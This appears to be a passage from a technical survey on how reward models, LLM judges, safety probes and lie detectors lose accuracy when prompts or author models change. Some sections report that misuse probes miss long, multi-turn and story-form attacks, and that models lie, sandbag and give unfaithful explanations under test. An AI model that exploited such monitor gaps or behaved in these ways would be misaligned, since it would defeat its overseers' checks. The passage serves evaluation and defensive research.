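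An implied reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. In the simplest case, every response is one token long and training adjusts only the final layer, which has a separate row of weights for each token. Training on "yes" and "no" leaves the rows for "sure" and "never" unchanged. The implied rewards of "sure" and "never" therefore stay equal however long training lasts, and the model can only guess between them.

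With longer answers, implied models can do worse than guessing. The researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agree with a statement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", over answers that disagree, then tested them on reworded pairs such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Explicit models ranked every reworded pair correctly, while implied models got about 2% right. This is consistent with the analysis: when two different tokens are both likely in the same position, raising the reward of an answer with one can lower the reward of a similar answer with the other.

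In a second set of runs, the models trained on 1,000 maths pairs. Both kinds scored about 97% on held-out pairs from the same source. On maths pairs from RewardBench, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implied ones 51.5%. On chat and code, both averaged between 50% and 52%. The explicit models stayed accurate on maths answers from another source but fell to about chance when the subject changed.

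The researchers also tested a simple LLM judge, which asks a language model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Trained on UltraFeedback, it scored 71.4% on the original pairs, 66.6% on the rewritten ones and 61.6% on new subjects, much like the explicit models.

### Does response shift hurt more than prompt shift?

LeVine and colleagues conclude that their reward model is more sensitive to shifts in responses than to shifts in prompts. It would be useful to have this as a general rule, since developers could then spend most of their testing budget on new author models. The argument for such a rule needs five premises:

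1. Translating the summaries lowered accuracy more than translating the texts.
2. The two translations were changes of comparable size.
3. The summary that annotators preferred was still the better one after the change.
4. Real shifts produce pairs like those in the test.
5. Other judges react in the same way, and to other kinds of change.

The measurements support the first premise, but each of the others is open to doubt.

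Whether prompt shift or response shift adds more error depends on how far the experimenter moves each factor. In the earlier example with hard questions and persuasive answers, prompt shift added 6.8 points of error and response shift added 4.8. If the share of persuasive answers had risen to 80% instead of 50%, response shift would have added 8.4 points, more than prompt shift.

Information theory does offer a common unit. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from an old distribution to a new one is the average, over inputs from the new one, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old. With primes for the new distributions, it splits exactly into a prompt part and a response part:

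$$\mathrm{KL}(P' \,\|\, P) = \mathrm{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) + \sum_x p'(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi'(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

But this measures how improbable the new inputs would have been in the old data, and an improbable input can still be easy to judge. If a language never occurred in the old data, both parts are infinite, so they can't be compared.

The scrambling test comes closer to a fair comparison, because it applied the same probability per word to texts and summaries. But a reader can still follow a long post after losing one word in six, while a short summary has little redundancy. LeVine and colleagues' method for detecting unfamiliar inputs also detected translated summaries more easily than translated texts, which suggests that for this model the summaries had changed more.

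In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare changes by their effect on the judge. They add noise such as typing errors to prompts, restyle responses, and record how far the reward model's confidence in the better answer falls for each pair. The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls, so an average fall of 4 points with a standard deviation of 8 gives 0.5. This puts the harm from both kinds of change on one scale, but it can't show that a typing error and a new format are equally large changes.

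If half the words in two summaries are random, neither may be better than the other. The original label may then be invalid, and a judge that scores 50% on such pairs isn't failing. Scrambling the source text leaves the summaries intact, so invalid labels would tend to exaggerate the harm from response shift in particular.

Translation and careful rewording are safer. For *M-RewardBench* (2024), a translated version of RewardBench, native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish checked a sample, and their choices suggest that translation preserved the original preferences. Razin and colleagues read 40 of their English rewordings and judged 39 valid. GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of all 400 as possibly invalid. Even if each of those 9 invalidated a different pair, they would affect 4.5% of the 200 pairs, less than the explicit models' drop of 6.5 points on reworded answers.

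The 2.0-point drop for prompts comes from pairing foreign texts with English summaries, which is rare in practice. If a chatbot that replies in the user's language gains French users, the texts and the summaries both change language. This is still pure prompt shift under the conditional definition, because the new users caused the summaries to change. The best estimate of the drop from the table is then 7.9 points rather than 2.0, though most of it appears only when the summaries change language too.

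A mismatch between the languages of the prompt and the response may also be a problem in itself. *CroCo* (2026) varied the prompt language in preference pairs used to train chatbots, and results were better when it matched the language of the chosen response. Italian was an exception, but it had only four evaluation sets. This evidence is indirect because it concerns chatbot training, not the accuracy of judges.

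The Reddit-to-news test has a related difficulty, because switching from Reddit posts to news articles also changes what the summaries are about. This is still pure prompt shift if the same models wrote both sets of summaries, but Lin and colleagues state only that the labellers were the same.

Later experiments confirm that judges do worse when responses are rewritten. The explicit models of Razin and colleagues lost 10.7 points on French responses and 9.0 on Spanish ones, compared with 6.8 and 5.9 for the older DeBERTa model. *reWordBench* (2025) also reports substantial losses for leading reward models on inputs rewritten to preserve their meaning or ranking. But Razin and colleagues' explicit models lost even more on new subjects. The maths and code sets also had different answers and labelling methods, so those losses don't measure prompt shift alone, but they are enough to rule out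 the idea that new answers always cause larger losses than new questions.

The effect of a new prompt also depends on what has changed in it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that score maths solutions. When a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. Swapping in another problem's question changed the scores more, and changing the numbers in the question changed them most. Those last two changes can make a correct solution wrong for the new question, so a good judge's scores should change. Averaging all three changes into one figure for prompt sensitivity would mix errors with appropriate score changes.

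*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later match to the original four-way design. It combines seen and unseen prompts with responses from seen and unseen models. A single reward model stands in for human preferences throughout, so the labelling rule stays fixed. The new responses come from other language models, which makes them more realistic than translations. The prompt and response shifts are still unequal, because an unseen prompt can be the same sort of question as the training prompts, while an unseen responder is always a different model. A small drop on unseen prompts would therefore be weak evidence of how a reward model performs on questions about a new subject.

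The ranking can also reverse when the outcome is something other than accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's test accuracy predicts the quality of a chatbot optimised against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as a stand-in for human preferences. When the optimised chatbot picked the best of several drafts, the rank correlation between accuracy and quality was 0.64 if the test responses came from the chatbot itself and 0.68 to 0.70 if they came from other models, so testing on the chatbot's own responses brought no benefit.

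Matching the test prompts to the task sometimes improved the prediction. Accuracy on maths prompts correlated with the outcome on maths at 0.61, while accuracy on other categories correlated with it at only 0.24 to 0.34. The pattern was weaker for chat and safety prompts, and it disappeared when the researchers trained the chatbot with reinforcement learning, although rewording the test prompts still weakened the prediction in that case. A developer choosing a reward model for a maths chatbot may therefore learn more from testing it on maths questions than from testing it on answers written by the right model.

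## Why judges fail on new questions

A reward model can learn to rank its training pairs correctly while making little use of the prompts. Training on pairs also doesn't determine the general level of its scores on each prompt. Neither problem shows up in pairwise accuracy on familiar questions, but both can cause errors when the questions change. Monitors learn from absolute labels instead of pairs, but two recent studies found that they also fail on kinds of prompts missing from their training data.

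### Rewards that depend mainly on the response

In most preference data sets, each pair of responses appears with only one prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that a judge can lower its training loss by using features of the responses alone. If annotators usually chose the longer response, rewarding length widens the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses, whatever the prompt.

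To look for this, they took pairs of responses from the training data of a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, and replaced the prompts with others from the same data. The gap between the two responses' rewards stayed centred on its original value. By itself this is weak evidence of a fault, because the new prompt can leave no correct preference. For example, two answers about wine stains are both useless replies to a question about tax.

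The researchers then split the reward gap $\Delta r$ between two responses into a prompt-related part and a *prompt-free* part, which is the same for every prompt:

$$\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) = \Delta r_{\text{related}}(x,y_1,y_2) + \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2).$$

The prompt-free gap is the number that, once subtracted, leaves the model with no preference on average over prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2)\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

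Suppose two prompts are equally likely and the gap is 3 on one and 2 on the other. Subtracting 2.5 leaves 0.5 and −0.5, which give probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. These average to 0.5, so the prompt-free gap is 2.5. The model prefers the first response under both prompts, and the prompt changes only how strongly. If the gaps were 3 and −3, the prompt-free gap would be zero and the preference would depend entirely on the prompt.

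One extreme prompt could dominate an average of the gaps, although averaging would be easier. If the gap is −1 on nine prompts and +100 on a tenth, the average is 9.1, which favours the first response even though the gap favours the second on nine of the prompts. The formula gives −0.78, which favours the second.

The average should cover the prompts that could plausibly have led to these two responses. When a developer's own model wrote the responses, the developer can compute how likely each prompt is to have led to them. For other data, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly sampled prompts. How much of the gap counts as prompt-free therefore depends partly on the weight they choose, and at a weight of 1, all of it would.

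They use the split to decide which pairs to train on. At each step, the algorithm trains on the pairs in a batch that have small prompt-free gaps and returns the others to the pool. For example, a pair that the model already ranks correctly because of length has a large prompt-free gap, so it goes back to the pool.

One of their experiments tests whether a reward model uses the prompt. They took half of the SHP preference data set and added a copy of each pair with a new instruction and the opposite label. If annotators had chosen the longer response, the new instruction asked for the shortest possible response, making the shorter one correct. A model that used the instruction could learn both preferences without conflict. With ordinary training, the added pairs lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's average on RewardBench from 52.0% to 46.4%, and the model came to favour responses that the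 original annotators had rejected. With the selective method, it scored 51.6%.

In another experiment, where the chosen response was the longer one in 80% of the training pairs, selective training raised the RewardBench average from 50.6% to 55.8%. These scores are close to chance, so the larger runs are more informative. On 300,000 pairs from a broader collection, the method raised the average from 72% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 66% to 75% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. But RewardBench differs from the training data in both its prompts and its responses, so these gains can't be credited to better handling of new questions alone.

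### Low sensitivity to the prompt is not robustness

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reward model depends on the conversation before a response. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF, then cut more and more from the start of each conversation.

| Share of the conversation removed | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
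| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Removing 90% of the conversation text lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and the researchers conclude that the model relies mostly on the response. But removing another 7% lowered accuracy by a further 6.6 points, so the words just before the response contributed more than everything earlier. This fits their finding that the information needed to judge a response tends to come near the end of the conversation. The model seems to make some use of the latest question but little of earlier turns. With almost no conversation left, it still ranked 61.8% of pairs correctly, so much of its signal comes from the responses alone.

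The researchers also edited conversations so that a good response no longer suited them, and the reward stayed high. In one example, it rose from 2.87 to 2.95. These were a few selected cases, and they compare one response's scores under two different prompts. Pairwise training gives no reason to expect such scores to be comparable. A better test would compare the gap between two responses' scores before and after the edit.

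A training experiment provides some evidence that judges make errors because they neglect the conversation. Dou and colleagues had a language model mark the relevant parts of each conversation and added a term to the loss that increases the reward model's attention to those parts. Average accuracy on four unfamiliar test sets rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. This gain is small compared with the 13-point gap in accuracy between those test sets and familiar data, though part of the gap may exist because the unfamiliar sets are harder.

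These results change how we should interpret the translation experiment of LeVine and colleagues, in which translating only the source texts lowered accuracy by 2 points. A reward model that never used the source text would have lost no accuracy. A small drop could therefore mean that the model understands French, or that it hardly used the source text in any language. The same doubt applies to the maths reward models that chose solutions almost as well without the question.

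A test can distinguish the two explanations only if its prompts change which response is better. RMGAP pairs each of four responses with a separate prompt written to suit it. A judge that ignored the prompt would score 25%, because it would pick the same response all four times and be right once. The same judge would look perfectly stable on any test where the new prompts leave the correct order unchanged.

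A judge that ignores the question and picks the longer answer could still lose accuracy in deployment, because new questions bring new answers, and the longer one may be better less often. Suppose the longer answer is better for 90% of requests for an explanation but for only 30% of requests for a single fact. The judge is then right 78% of the time when a fifth of the requests are for single facts, and 42% of the time when four-fifths are.

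Rewarding a response for matching its prompt has limits too. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. During reward-model training, they used the reconstruction error as a sign that a response had strayed from the request. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. But the error did not distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones better than chance, so it does not measure overall quality. It also tends to be high for refusals of dangerous requests and low for harmful answers, which match the request closely. The researchers therefore switch the signal off for pairs in which the chosen response looks much less relevant than the rejected one.

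### A free constant for every prompt

Even a reward model that uses the prompt well can give misleading scores on new questions, because pairwise training sets no zero point. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, write the freedom as

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ can be any function of the prompt. It cancels within a pair, so training can't fix its value. *From Approximation to Emergence* states the result as a proposition that preference likelihood is "invariant to prompt shifts". In that book, a prompt shift is the added constant $C(x)$, not a change in which prompts people send.

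Suppose a company blocks every response that scores below 0, a threshold that worked well on cooking questions. Users then start asking about law and medicine, where the constants happen to differ.

| Question | $C(x)$ | Good answer | Bad answer | Gap | Result with a threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0 | 2 | −1 | 3 | Both decisions correct |
| Law | −4 | −2 | −5 | 3 | Good answer blocked |
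| Medicine | +4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | Bad answer allowed |

The gap is 3 for every question, so the model ranks all three pairs correctly, with a confidence of $\sigma(3)$, or 95%. The threshold misclassifies two of the six answers. Lowering it would let through more bad answers on medicine or cooking before the good one on law. If we pool the answers, a good one outscores a bad one in six of the nine combinations, so the AUROC is 0.67.

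Prompt shift can therefore break a pointwise judge, which scores responses one at a time against a fixed standard, without harming a pairwise one. This is an inference from the formula, since Wang and colleagues don't discuss new kinds of prompt. The formula also doesn't determine how much $C(x)$ varies in a real reward model. One network computes all the scores, so similar prompts may well have similar constants, and a threshold tuned on a broad sample of questions may work for others like them. A developer can check by having people mark a few hundred responses on the new subject as acceptable or unacceptable and seeing whether the old threshold still separates them.

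Several common uses of reward models avoid this problem. Picking the best of several drafts compares responses to one prompt, so the constant cancels. The constant also doesn't change which policy is best under the standard reinforcement learning objective, because it adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward on a prompt. But a chart of a chatbot's average reward in production could rise or fall only because users asked about different subjects. For the same reason, a rule that keeps every training example scoring above 2 could favour some subjects over others.

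Wang and colleagues warn that any non-linear transformation of the reward is sensitive to $C(x)$. They remove $C(x)$ by subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. For harmlessness training, they use a stock refusal as the reference, and for helpfulness training, they subtract an estimate of the 85th percentile of the rewards for the starting model's own answers. In the example, a reference answer that scored 0.5 on cooking would score −3.5 on law. After subtraction, good answers score 1.5 and bad ones −1.5 on both subjects, so one threshold works for both.

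*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) instead lets annotators reject all the responses as well as choose the best one, and fixes the reward for rejection at 0. A positive reward then means that annotators are predicted to be more likely to choose that response than to reject them all. If two responses have rewards of 1 and −0.5, the model predicts that annotators choose the first 63% of the time, the second 14% and neither 23%. Zero therefore marks the same threshold for every prompt, including those for which annotators have higher standards. But the model learns where that threshold lies from labelled prompts, so it could still be wrong on unfamiliar ones.

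*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends using a separate calibration layer to convert rewards into probabilities before deciding what to block. A layer that takes only the score can't correct for different constants. In the table, a bad answer on medicine scores 3 and a good answer on cooking scores 2, so any rule that treats higher scores as better will get at least one of them wrong.

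### Probes trained on short prompts

Safety classifiers and activation probes learn from examples marked harmful or harmless, which fixes the zero point of their scores on the training data. A change in the prompts can still move those scores across a threshold. The cyber-misuse probes of Kramár and colleagues provide an unusually clean test of this effect because they monitor only what users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so any loss of accuracy comes from the prompts.

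The researchers trained most of their probes on about 3,200 short examples. Google's models accept prompts of up to about a million tokens, but training on such long prompts cost 22 times as much because storing their activations takes so much memory. To test the probes on long prompts, they placed a harmful request before, after or among the contents of several code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

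| How the probe combines its token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest attention-weighted average of any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The four probes differ by about 5 points on short attacks, but on long attacks the two that average over the whole prompt miss nearly all of them. A harmful request is a tiny part of a long prompt, so it barely changes the average. Suppose each of 50 harmful tokens scores +3 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is +1 and the probe estimates a 73% probability of harm. If the same request is in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is about −1 and the estimate falls to 27%.

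An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look relevant, but in a long enough prompt the ordinary tokens still outweigh them. If each harmful token has 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, 50 harmful tokens have 99% of the total weight in a 100-token prompt but less than 1% in a million-token prompt.

Taking a maximum avoids the dilution, since harmless text elsewhere can't lower the highest score. But a longer prompt has more positions where the probe can raise a false alarm. If each position has an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt causes one 59% of the time. The moving-average probe flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts, and one variant that takes the highest token score for each of its 20 attention heads flagged 82%.

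Kramár and colleagues chose the probe in the last row of the table for further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average as its score. An isolated odd token affects this score less than it would affect a plain maximum, and text outside that window doesn't affect it. This change let the researchers keep using their short training data.

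Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe on long prompts, which reduced its misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%. Its misses on other unfamiliar prompts fell much less, from 35.9% to 29.3% on multi-turn attacks and from 43.4% to 35.5% on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Its misses on known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, rose slightly from 2.4% to 3.3%. They conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data. In this comparison, adding long prompts to the training data mainly helped with long attacks.

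Multi-turn attacks and deliberate evasion remain unsolved. The selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several messages, and 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same text, missed 14% and 21%. Passing the probe's uncertain cases to a language model lowers the overall error further. Language models can also do worse on long prompts. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones.

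A single overall score can hide failures like these. The short-trained attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and the selected probe missed 3%, but their scores on the researchers' weighted test error were 3.5% and 2.6%. The validation data contained no long prompts, so a developer who chose a probe using only those data would have had no warning.

### Lie detectors and new kinds of lie

Both examples so far have a fairly mechanical cause, and better arithmetic helps with both. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that is harder to explain. The project, part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether a language model can learn to report its own lies. Earlier lie detectors had generalised badly, and one suspected cause was that they were trained on lies from other models or from scripts. Hopkins and colleagues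 removed this mismatch by fine-tuning each detector on the same model's own lies.

They created 12 situations designed to make models say false things. In some, the model first answers a factual question neutrally and then plays a company spokesperson with a reason to deny the facts. In others, it agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. In one, the model plays chess after being warned that it will be shut down if it plays too well, which tests for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. Another marks a wrong answer with a star, after examples in which the starred answer was always correct. The model often picks the starred answer and gives a reason that doesn't mention the star.

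The researchers fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. Because the same model produced all the lies and only the situations differed, this is prompt shift under the conditional definition.

On lie types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 before fine-tuning to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor combining more types of lie in the training data closed the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. A detector with a fixed threshold could do worse on new lies than these AUROC figures suggest.

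Detectors transferred between situations that looked alike. Training on cases where the model denied being able to draw with text characters helped them detect deliberately bad chess, and training on one form of agreement with users helped them detect others. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, and detectors trained on other lies hardly ever caught sandbagging. The researchers conclude that the detectors had learned the surface features of each situation, such as a denial of ability, rather than a general sign of deception.

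One of their three explanations is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the starred-answer test, the process that writes the explanation may have no information that the star decided the choice, and in that case training can't teach the model to report it. Asking about the transcript in the third person ("Did the AI in this conversation lie?") worked better than asking the model about itself, which fits this explanation but also a simpler one, that a model playing a role avoids breaking character.

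Some of the supposed lies may be reflexes. A model that is unsure of an answer might change it when a user disagrees, without intending to mislead. A detector trained on such cases would learn to recognise agreement rather than lying. The prompt may also change what the model believes. A model playing a spokesperson may represent the company's story as true while it plays the part, in which case contradicting its earlier answer isn't a lie.

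The last two explanations imply that some labels are wrong, and the researchers found other reasons to doubt the labels. When GPT-5 reviewed the original labels with full information about each case, it changed about 25% of them. It changed 46% for one type, in which models judge statements presented as their own. In a check of about ten examples per type, GPT-5's verdicts matched a human annotator's on all the sycophancy examples but on only 70% of those with unfaithful explanations.

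Random labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If 10% of the labels in each class were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.90, and the error rate would have to be about 28% to lower that to 0.72. Errors that common should also have kept the detectors well below 0.95 on familiar lies. Systematic errors are a more serious possibility. For example, if the labels marked every change of role as a lie, a detector could score well by spotting changes of role, but that wouldn't help it detect other types of lie.

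Without fine-tuning, larger models often did better than smaller ones. Qwen3-235B, with a simple prompt, detected its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie and the wording of the question. The two models judged different sets of lies, so size may not explain the whole difference. Qwen's high scores before fine-tuning also left little room to test whether fine-tuning generalises better in a larger model, and the researchers' attempts to test this were inconclusive.

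Both monitoring studies show why developers should hold out whole categories of prompt and not only a random slice. Singh and colleagues' fine-tuned LLM judges also lost accuracy on questions absent from training, even though those questions came from the same kinds of source. Holding out a category gives a better estimate of performance on the next unfamiliar category, provided that both differ from the training data about as much.

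## Why judges fail on answers from a different model

A judge that reads text, unlike an activation probe, can keep running unchanged when a developer replaces the author model. But it may become less accurate, even if nobody has optimised the new author against it. The new author's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot, or they may differ from the mistakes in the judge's training data. Retraining on the new author's answers should help with unfamiliar mistakes but may do little about ones that are hard to spot. Some judges also favour text from their own or related models, which distorts comparisons between authors.

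### Judges trained on weak authors and tested on strong ones

Singh and colleagues measured how well fine-tuned LLM judges perform as author models improve. They divided nine author models into a weak and a strong group by how often they answered a question correctly in a single attempt. The weak models were smaller or older ones such as Gemma-2-9B, and the strong models included Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B. On DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, the weak models got 17% to 26% right and the strong models 42% to 50%. On MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, the ranges were 34% to 43% and 56% to 69%.

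The researchers fine-tuned three models as judges, each with SFT, DPO, and both together. For each of these nine combinations, they trained one judge on weak authors' answers and another on strong authors'. Both answers in a pair came from the same author, and the weak and strong test pairs covered the same questions. No judge received answers written by the model it was built from.

The table gives consistent accuracy on DeepScaleR questions that were absent from training. A judge that guessed independently in each order would score 25%.

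| Judge | Training | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 44.1% | 42.2% |
| | DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| | Both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| | DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 57.2% | 59.2% |
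| | Both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| | DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| | Both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Singh and colleagues define five measures, each the difference between two accuracies. The averages and ranges below cover all the DeepScaleR judges.

| Measure | Definition | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | For a judge trained on weak authors, accuracy on strong answers minus accuracy on weak ones | −3.6 | −6.2 to −0.9 |
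| RefreshAdvantage | On strong answers, accuracy after training on strong authors minus accuracy after training on weak ones | +4.1 | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| BackCompatibility | The same difference between the two judges, but on weak answers | −1.1 | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| CompatibilityShift | For a judge trained on strong authors, accuracy on weak answers minus accuracy on strong ones | −1.6 | −3.4 to +1.9 |
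| QuestionGen | With the same author group in training and testing, accuracy on unseen questions minus accuracy on seen ones | −4.9 | −10.2 to +0.6 |

Every judge trained on answers from weak models did worse on answers from strong ones, and every judge did better on strong models' answers after training on them. This gain was at most 2.0 points with SFT alone, but 4.0 to 7.6 points with recipes that included DPO. Ministral-8B had the largest gain, with SFT and DPO together. (The paper's text credits this gain to Mistral-24B with DPO, but the accuracies in its appendix give that judge a gain of 4.4 points.) Each test set had 2,500 pairs, so sampling error alone is about one point for each accuracy, and the smallest differences mean little.

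Judges trained on strong authors also scored answers from weak authors well. They were at most 3.3 points behind judges trained on the weak authors, and were ahead in three of the nine combinations. A developer who retrains a judge for a new author can therefore usually keep using it to score the old one.

The shifts did less damage on MMLU-Pro, where the appendix covers two of the three judges. Judges trained on answers from weak models lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on answers from strong models, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that changing the answering model matters less for questions that test knowledge than for long mathematical reasoning. The MMLU-Pro judges also had only 10,000 training examples instead of 70,000, so they may have specialised less in the models that wrote their training answers.

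### Harder to judge, or only unfamiliar?

Answers from strong models may be harder for every judge, including one that has trained on such answers, so a negative FutureProof value doesn't show that the judge needs new training data.

The untrained models' accuracies give some idea of this difficulty, since those models hadn't learned to judge either group. Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.8% on weak answers and 27.8% on strong ones, Ministral-8B 33.8% and 29.1%, and Mistral-24B 40.8% and 38.0%. The average drop was 3.5 points, while the judges trained on weak authors lost 3.6. Taken alone, this would suggest that nearly all of the trained judges' loss came from difficulty.

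The trained judges give a different estimate. Suppose strong answers are $d$ points harder than weak ones for a judge equally familiar with both, unfamiliar authors cost $u$ points in either direction, and strong answers are better training material in general by $q$ points. Then

$$\text{FutureProof} = -(d+u), \qquad \text{CompatibilityShift} = d-u,$$
$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = q+u, \qquad \text{BackCompatibility} = q-u.$$

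The averages in the table give $u = 2.6$, $d = 1.0$ and $q = 1.5$, so difficulty would account for just over a quarter of the loss. These formulas always fit because all four measures come from the same four accuracies, so the fit is not evidence that their assumptions hold. For example, unfamiliar authors might lower accuracy more in one direction than the other. Training of either kind may also teach judges to find mistakes that untrained models miss, which would make strong answers less difficult to judge after training. The share due to difficulty is therefore uncertain.

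RefreshAdvantage avoids this problem by comparing two judges on the same answers. The difficulty of those answers cancels, leaving the improvement from the new data. This improvement includes $q$ as well as $u$, but a developer who retrains gets both.

The two measures can rank judges in opposite orders. Llama-3.1-8B with SFT lost 4.2 points on strong authors and recovered only 0.3 from training on them. Ministral-8B with DPO lost 1.6 points but gained 4.3 from the same kind of training. A developer who looked only at FutureProof would retrain the judge that had less to gain. Measuring RefreshAdvantage, however, requires training a second judge.

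Accuracy fell on unseen questions in 17 of 18 DeepScaleR comparisons, the exception being Ministral-8B trained with SFT on strong authors. Before training, the three models did almost equally well on both sets of questions, with an average difference of 0.3 points. The unseen questions were therefore about as hard as the seen ones, and the 4.9-point fall comes from training on the seen ones. The judges may have remembered some of the correct answers, in which case the score on seen questions is inflated and the score on unseen ones is the better guide to accuracy in deployment.

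*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that models that write better solutions make mistakes that are harder to spot. The researchers used 15 language models both to write solutions and to judge them, without training any of them to judge. Each judge read one solution at a time and decided whether it was correct. To compare the models' mistakes fairly, the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

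As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions from stronger models, so a preference for the Qwen family can't be the main reason. Wrong solutions from weak models tended to contradict themselves, while those from strong models might miss a case early on and then build a coherent argument on that mistake. A separate language model also found fewer surface errors in stronger models' solutions. Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the trend. If a key is wrong, a judge that accepts a correct solution is counted as missing a mistake, and this happens more often with strong models because they write more correct solutions.

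In this experiment, judges accepted fewer correct solutions as the problems became harder, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. When they rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. Overall accuracy would not distinguish between rejecting correct answers to hard questions and accepting wrong answers from strong authors.

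The model that wrote the answers also affects how much a judge helps as a filter. On a set of fairly easy maths problems, Gemma-2-9B scored 10.3 points below Gemma-2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap narrowed to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes. Switching to a stronger author can therefore improve filtered accuracy less than the unfiltered scores suggest. A stronger judge may not help much either, because GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a judge shrank as the authors improved.

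### Judging the steps of a reasoning model

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, while an *outcome reward model* scores the solution as a whole. Early evidence suggested that process reward models work better on solutions from a new model. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), both kinds were trained on solutions from Mistral-MetaMath-7B and then used to pick the best of several solutions from stronger models. When the solutions came from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, performance dropped with the outcome models but still rose slightly with the process models.

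Learned judges have much more trouble with answers from more recent models. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians marked 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 at finding the first mistake on the older benchmark ProcessBench and 37.3 on the new one. This is a joint shift, because the questions are harder and the models answering them are stronger. The marking is also strict. On the task of marking every step, the judge's published scores imply that it accepted about 90% of correct steps but caught only 22% of wrong ones. Strong answerers had a similar effect in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

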